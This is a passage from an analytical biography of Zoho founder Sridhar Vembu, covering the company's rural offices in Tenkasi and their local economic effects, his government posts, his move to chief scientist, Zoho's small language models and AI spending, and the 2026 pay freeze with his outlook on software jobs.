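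Zoho Desk is decent evidence that a team in a village can build software that sells around the world. However, the failure of the five-person offices suggests that programmers, especially new ones, need enough experienced colleagues nearby. At the Tenkasi office, about half of the employees in the study, and 85% of the managers, had also worked at other Zoho sites.

Most of Zoho's staff have not moved. The share in rural and small-town offices rose from about 5% in 2020 to about 17% in 2023. In October 2025 The Week reported that more than 3,000 people worked in some 100 such offices, still about 17% of the workforce, but this count included people in medium-sized cities. In *We're taking opportunities closer to where the talent is*, an undated page on Zoho's website, Vembu predicted that half of the employees would work from smaller, rural centres within five years.

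### Pay and staff turnover

Open Magazine reported that Zoho used the same pay scale at all its Indian development centres in 2019, so a salary went further in Tenkasi than in Chennai. If the pay scale is still the same everywhere, Zoho saves money in Tenkasi on land and recruitment but not on wages. Of the 20 managers in the 2021 study, 70% thought their pay matched the industry's and 15% thought it was below average. One employee complained that other companies paid well for the same kind of work.

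In 2019, about 2% of Zoho's employees in Tenkasi left each year, compared with 7.5% in Chennai. In an office of 300, that is about six departures a year instead of 22. The lower turnover probably reflects cheaper living and being close to family, but it could also reflect how few other software companies there were to go to in Tenkasi.

### What Tenkasi has gained

No independent study of Zoho's effect on the district appears to exist. For the 2021 study, the consultants agreed their starting hypotheses with Zoho, got their contact lists from the company, and showed it the questionnaires in advance. They had no similar district for comparison, and the 23 members of the general public they interviewed were all men.

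Even so, they were fairly cautious. They found clear benefits for employees, students and suppliers, but rated the effect on the general population as low because Zoho was so small compared with the local economy. Zoho's press release left out the low rating. Its web page also lists as a finding of the study that Zoho was one of the main reasons Tenkasi became a separate district in 2019, but in the study this is the opinion of three local officials.

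A rough calculation supports the consultants' judgement. Tenkasi district had a projected 1.59 million people in 2020. Output per person was ₹118,000 in 2016–17 in Tirunelveli district, which then included Tenkasi. That gives a local economy of about ₹18,800 crore a year. If Zoho's 1,200 employees earn an average of ₹15 lakh each, which is a guess, their pay comes to ₹180 crore, or about 1% of the total, and less after allowing for growth since 2017. This is a lot of money for the villages around the office, but Vembu's claim that 1,000–2,000 jobs "will transform the entire district", reported in CIOTechOutlook's *Zoho to set up offices in 100 rural districts* (2022), seems much too strong.

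Dhanush Kumar, the MP for Tenkasi, told India's lower house in *Regarding establishment of special Economic Zone in Tenkasi Parliamentary Constituency, Tamil Nadu* that young people and recent graduates there had "no employment opportunities". He was asking for a special economic zone, so he had a reason to describe conditions as bleak, but he was speaking at least eight years after Zoho arrived.

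Some local businesses have done well. Six of the 16 suppliers in the study said their earnings had risen by more than 20%, though the officials thought only firms dealing with Zoho or its suppliers had benefited. Zoho gives its employees three free meals a day, so some of the money they might have spent in local restaurants goes to its suppliers instead. The Week described a couple who earn ₹20,000 a day by delivering 50 to 75 kg of vegetables to the office. That would be at least about ₹270 a kilo, several times what ordinary vegetables cost, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

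By all accounts, rents and land prices have risen, but nobody seems to have measured how much of this is due to Zoho. Some residents blamed the company for 50–60% of the increase in rents. Officials said that employees were also buying farmland and pushing up its price. Rising prices and rents benefit property owners but hurt tenants and anyone hoping to buy.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that local people get few of the senior jobs. Only two of the 20 managers in the study came from Tenkasi or Tirunelveli. That share may rise with time, because 86% of the other employees were in their twenties. The head of the Tenkasi office, Rakeeb Mohamed Mubeen, is from Tirunelveli and has been there since the office was in a shed. Vembu answers that people who start young advance early. He introduced Open Magazine's reporter to a 26-year-old who was leading a computer science project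 and already had six years' experience.

A more serious worry is dependence on a single employer. In Founding Fuel's *Building Back Better*, Vembu said that in many of the places Zoho goes to, "we are the only employer of note". He presented this as an advantage because Zoho wanted to hire people whose lives it could change. But it also leaves those people with few alternatives if Zoho stops hiring, especially if they don't have a degree. Teachers at the Tenkasi school told the consultants that they could expand only as long as Zoho had enough vacancies. By August 2026, Vembu was saying that hiring had slowed across Indian IT, according to Hindustan Times' *‘We are not creating new jobs’* (2026).

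He hopes other companies will grow up around the offices, as they did in Chennai, where he says former Zoho employees have started 1,000 firms. More than three-quarters of the students in the study were confident they could find work outside Zoho, but few can have tried to.

Other companies may find the model hard to copy. Zoho took five years to get from six people in a shed to a finished product, and it had profits from its older software and no outside investors to satisfy. The district also had plenty of educated young people. By contrast, Zoho's rural office in Kawane, Japan, is in a town of 6,000 where only 20 children were born in a year, and Vembu told Outlook Business that the company had to attract people there with its facilities and the quaintness of the place. He responds to doubts about recruitment in India by saying that candidates may not want to move to Bengaluru for a job,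 whereas hundreds apply when a company advertises locally.

### Newer sites

Zoho has kept opening offices in small towns. DT Next's *Taking aggressive steps to open offices in rural areas* reported a new campus at Tharuvai, in Tirunelveli district, and an expansion around Kumbakonam, near Vembu's ancestral village. Zoho Schools began teaching at both in 2025, with 15–20 students each.

In July 2025 Zoho opened a research centre in Kottarakkara, a small town in Kerala where it had started an office the year before. The centre has room for 250 people and works on AI and robotics. At the same time, Zoho bought Asimov Robotics, a start-up from Kochi, also in Kerala, according to The Week's *Zoho Corp Expands R D with New Campus in Kottarakkara Kerala* (2025). The Federal reported that by then 40 interns from Zoho's local training programme had become full-time employees.

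In September 2026 Vembu looked beyond software, calling for research and small-scale, sophisticated manufacturing in India's rural districts to create good jobs there and take pressure off the big cities. Open Magazine's *Are India’s Biggest Cities Hoarding the Best Jobs?* pointed out that this would take investment, skills, infrastructure and local economies able to sustain specialised work. Manufacturing is likely to be harder to move than software, because a factory needs suppliers, machinery and reliable transport as well as trained people.

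## Public offices, and the change from chief executive to chief scientist

The Indian government announced Vembu's Padma Shri, in the trade and industry category, on 25 January 2021. He was one of 102 recipients that year. On 3 February he announced his appointment to the National Security Advisory Board.

He later took on two posts in higher education. According to IIITDM's *Former Chairman*, he was chairman of IIITDM, a state engineering institute near Chennai, from 25 August 2023 to 24 August 2026. The chairman presides over the governing board, while a director runs the institute day to day. The institute's profile of Vembu describes his company and awards at length but mentions nothing he did as chairman.

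In April 2024 the government also appointed him to a three-year term on the University Grants Commission, which sets standards for Indian universities and distributes public money to them (The News Minute, *Zoho co-founder Sridhar Vembu appointed as UGC member*). He was an unusual choice because Zoho Schools offers an alternative to university.

### The National Security Advisory Board

India's National Security Council, made up of senior ministers and officials, advises the prime minister. The National Security Adviser, Ajit Doval, runs its secretariat, and the advisory board gives the secretariat longer-term analysis from outside the government. Most of the board's members are retired diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials, with a few academics and engineers. The first board, set up in 1998, drafted India's nuclear doctrine.

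Each member takes on a particular study, which goes to the secretariat and then to the ministries that would act on it, according to StratNews Global's *Tech Entrepreneur Sridhar Vembu Included In Advisory Body On National Security*. The other new members in 2021 included a former head of the Indian space agency and a former ambassador to the United States. In a tweet quoted in The News Minute's *Zoho founder Sridhar Vembu now part of NSA's advisory board*, Vembu thanked Doval and wrote that he had come back to India to work on rural development through technology, and that the board was another chance to serve the country. Neither the subject of his study nor any advice he gave appears to be public.

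It is also unclear when he left. Members normally serve for two years, which would have taken him to early 2023, but the government can extend their terms. On 30 April 2025 it appointed six new members and made former intelligence chief Alok Joshi the chairman, according to The Week's *Govt revamps NSAB appoints 6 new members* (2025). The board has 15 seats, and ThePrint's *Modi government revamps NSA Board* did not name the people in the other eight. The Tribune's *National Security Advisory Board revamped, ex-R&AW chief Alok Joshi appointed head* named members of the new board without mentioning Vembu.

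Later articles disagree about whether he was still on the board. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, described him as a member after he had stepped down as chief executive, while National Herald's *Why Zoho is back in focus after Modi’s endorsement of Sridhar Vembu* described him as a former member. BOOM may have been repeating an old biography, so he had probably left by the end of April 2025, but the government does not seem to have announced his departure.

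### The RSS event and government business

In January 2020, before any of these appointments, Vembu agreed to be chief guest at a Chennai event of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which India's ruling party, the BJP, grew. Critics threatened to boycott Zoho's products. Vembu attended anyway, and replied that it was a personal choice and that he and his critics should each follow their own conscience.

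The government has since become an important customer. Zoho won a seven-year contract in 2023 to host official email, and by October 2025 about 1.2 million central government employees had moved to its system. BOOM raised the concern that India's freedom-of-information law might not cover official records held by a private company, although the government remains responsible for them.

National Herald wrote that Vembu's appearances at RSS events and his comments on Tamil Nadu politics had contributed to a perception that Zoho's rise coincided with a growing closeness to the government. Vembu has also long argued that India should depend less on foreign software, a position that matches government policy and suits Zoho's business interests. None of this shows that his advisory posts helped Zoho win the contract.

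### The handover of January 2025

Vembu announced on 27 January 2025 that he was stepping down after about 25 years as chief executive to become chief scientist. He cited the challenges and opportunities facing the company, including recent developments in AI, and said he would work full time on research and development while continuing his rural work. He wrote on X that Zoho's future depended entirely on how well it handled research, and that he was very happy to return to hands-on technical work. Sivapriyan reported in *Sridhar Vembu steps down as Zoho Corp CEO* that the post of chief scientist was new, and noted speculation that Vembu might go into politics.

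Shailesh Kumar Davey, the only co-founder who had stayed with Vembu throughout, became group chief executive. Tony Thomas took charge of the American business, Rajesh Ganesan of ManageEngine, and Vembu's brother Mani of Zoho.com, the division that sells online business software.

Zoho replaced Vembu with people who already knew the company well. According to Constellation Research's *Zoho CEO Sridhar Vembu steps back, becomes Chief Scientist*, he had said in an interview the year before that Zoho could not hire outsiders and expect them to be productive within two weeks, so it had to develop its own people.

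Vembu remained partly involved in management. For example, he announced the pay freeze of October 2026 and said he had apologised to the staff for it. He evidently still speaks for the company on money and jobs, though outsiders cannot easily tell how many of these decisions are his.

### Zoho's language models

Zoho has published more about the results of its research than about who did it. In July 2025, less than six months after the handover, it announced Zia LLM, a family of three large language models. Such models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. The Zia models had 1.3 billion, 2.6 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Zoho trained them on Nvidia hardware. It also announced speech-recognition models for English and Hindi.

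Zoho designed the language models for tasks in its own products, such as extracting data from documents, summarising text, answering questions from a customer's own files and writing code. The models are small enough that the largest, at two bytes per parameter, needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single graphics processor. Small models cannot match the best ones on hard problems, but they are much cheaper to run, and tasks such as pulling the date and total from an invoice do not require a very capable model. Customers' data can also stay on Zoho's servers. For harder tasks, customers can connect Zoho's software to other companies' models.

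Zoho did much of the preparation for its models before Vembu became chief scientist. In October 2024 the company said it had spent more than $10 million on Nvidia's technology over the previous year and would spend another $10 million in the next. Vembu was responsible for that decision as chief executive. His personal contribution to the models as chief scientist is not public.

### Compilers, data and verification

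In June 2026 Vembu wrote that Zoho was investing in data curation, reinforcement learning and, "most crucially", compilers that would let it verify what AI produces, according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026). Data curation means choosing and cleaning the examples a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

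A compiler translates code into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. If the language is strict enough, the compiler can catch a program that adds a price to a date or uses memory after freeing it. These checks become more valuable when AI writes code faster than people can read it. They could also help train AI, because a compiler can score millions of attempts automatically.

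A compiler can check only rules that somebody has written down. A program that charges sales tax twice may compile without errors, because the language has no rule that tax is due once. To catch that mistake, programmers would need to test the result or state the tax rule in a form that a machine can check. Compilers can therefore do part of the checking of AI's output, but people still have to specify what the software should do.

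Vembu used "we" when writing about this work and did not say which parts he led. The project fits his stated wish to return to technical work better than anything else the company has described. Zoho does not appear to have published a compiler, a test result or a date from the project, so outsiders cannot yet judge it.

### The company's cloud and the abandoned chip plan

Zoho's Catalyst service lets outside developers build and run programs on the company's own cloud. In October 2026 the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that students would get the service free. Zoho began building the cloud long before Vembu became chief scientist in January 2025, so it belongs to his record as chief executive.

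The robotics work in Kerala is newer, but Zoho acquired much of that expertise by buying a start-up, so the work is weak evidence about Vembu's own research.

The most ambitious project was a chip factory. In 2024 Zoho was reportedly planning to invest about $700 million, nearly twice its later annual profit, and it sought government subsidies. In May 2025 Vembu said the board had shelved the plan because the business needed so much capital that it required government support, and Zoho was not confident enough in the technology to take taxpayers' money.

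Zoho could not have built a chip factory the way Vembu built AdventNet, by starting small and paying for the rest out of sales, because a chip factory costs hundreds of millions of dollars before it sells anything.

Vembu has kept some connection with the chip industry. On 3 July 2026 he visited India's vice-president with Ananthan Ayyasamy, founder of the chip company Tensemi (Tenkasi Semiconductors), according to the Vice President of India's *Shri Sridhar Vembu, Chief Scientist and Co-founder of Zoho Corporation* (2026). The notice does not mention any role for Vembu or Zoho in the company.

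Vembu's reasons for doing all this in India are partly political. In an October 2025 interview, he said that other countries increasingly use technology as a weapon and that India urgently needs to develop its own, according to Storyboard18's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu champions Swadeshi tech* (2025). *Swadeshi*, meaning "of one's own country", was a slogan of the movement against British rule. Zoho has so far met this goal only in part. It controls its own models and cloud, but it trained the models on American hardware, and the chip plan that might have reduced such dependence failed.

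### Restraint on AI spending

In May 2026 Vembu warned that the share prices of the largest technology companies looked like a bubble that could exceed the dot-com boom. He compared the companies' market values with their annual revenue and cited Scott McNealy, who ran Sun Microsystems during that boom. According to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*, McNealy had argued that a company priced at ten times its revenue would have to perform extraordinarily well for many years to justify the price.

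Zoho's own profit margin is about 26%. If an investor paid ten times revenue for a company with the same margin, and the company never grew, its profits would take 38 years to add up to the price. If it grew 25% a year, they would take about 11 years. A high price is therefore a bet on fast growth rather than proof of a bubble, and Vembu's warning is right only if that growth doesn't happen.

In June he applied the same reasoning to data centres. He cited IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna's view that the multi-trillion-dollar construction boom was a bubble, and said that Zoho would not chase it. Zoho had limited choice, because it pays for its investments out of its own revenue, and a trillion dollars is more than 2,500 times its annual profit. It could have borrowed or sold shares to spend somewhat more, but it could never have competed with the largest companies on size.

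Zoho's restraint has not protected it from the boom, because it still has to buy servers in the same market as companies that spend far more. Vembu said that server prices had risen fourfold by October. If the boom ends and prices fall, Zoho will benefit from having waited.

### Pay, hiring and the future of software jobs

In August 2026, Vembu said that money that would have gone to new employees was going to AI and data centres instead, partly because of the price of servers and memory (Rediff, *Sridhar Vembu On Why AI Is Not Creating New IT Jobs*, 2026). As a hypothetical example, if the price of a server rose from $10,000 to $40,000, the extra $30,000 would pay three or four new graduates of Zoho Schools for a year.

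When Vembu announced the pay freeze on 13 October, he mentioned that staff numbers had not grown for 18 months. That period must have begun around April 2025, about three months after the handover. In the same post he called the outlook for software jobs in general "grim". He wrote that Zoho was reinventing itself and that it would become clear over the next three to five years whether this had worked.

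His promise to try to avoid mass layoffs was weaker than his earlier position. When Vembu stepped down as chief executive, Sivapriyan reported that Vembu had often said Zoho would never resort to layoffs because it sold so many products in so many regions. Diversification helps when one product or country does badly, but offers little protection when the price of servers rises for every product at once. Two days after announcing the pay freeze, Vembu called layoffs normal among companies that sell software as a service. According to Business Today's *Layoffs are ‘normal in SaaS’* (2026), he said that when AI allows a smaller team to do the same work, Zoho retrains the others to develop new products or help customers.

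On 29 October he widened the warning to "any job performed on the computer". IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) reported that he wrote of a growing risk that one person using AI could do the work of ten. He did not expect 90% of these workers to have nothing to do, because businesses that could never afford a software engineer or a digital marketer might now hire one. But he expected the adjustment to be painful, and said people could only accept that it was coming and prepare.

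Vembu had been less alarmed early in 2025. That March he readily agreed that AI would write 90% of code, saying that 90% of what programmers write is boilerplate, routine code that differs little from one program to the next. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI lets one programmer do the work of ten. If a programmer spends half the working day on boilerplate and AI does all of it instantly, the programmer becomes only twice as productive. For one programmer to do the work of ten, AI has to save 90% of the programmer's time, including much of the time spent on design, testing and finding faults. By May 2025 Vembu was warning that AI could destroy many software jobs, so his view had begun to change well before Zoho froze its pay.

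His hope for new customers depends on how much more work they would buy. If each person does the work of ten, employment stays level only if customers want ten times as much work. If they want three times as much, 30% of the jobs remain. In August, Vembu himself had questioned whether the world needed more software when the market was saturated.

The two statements are compatible if the saturated market is the one for standard products, such as Zoho's, and the new demand is for software made to order. A small manufacturer that now rents a general-purpose program might instead pay one engineer with AI tools to build exactly what it needs. That would create work for programmers, but Zoho could lose a customer.
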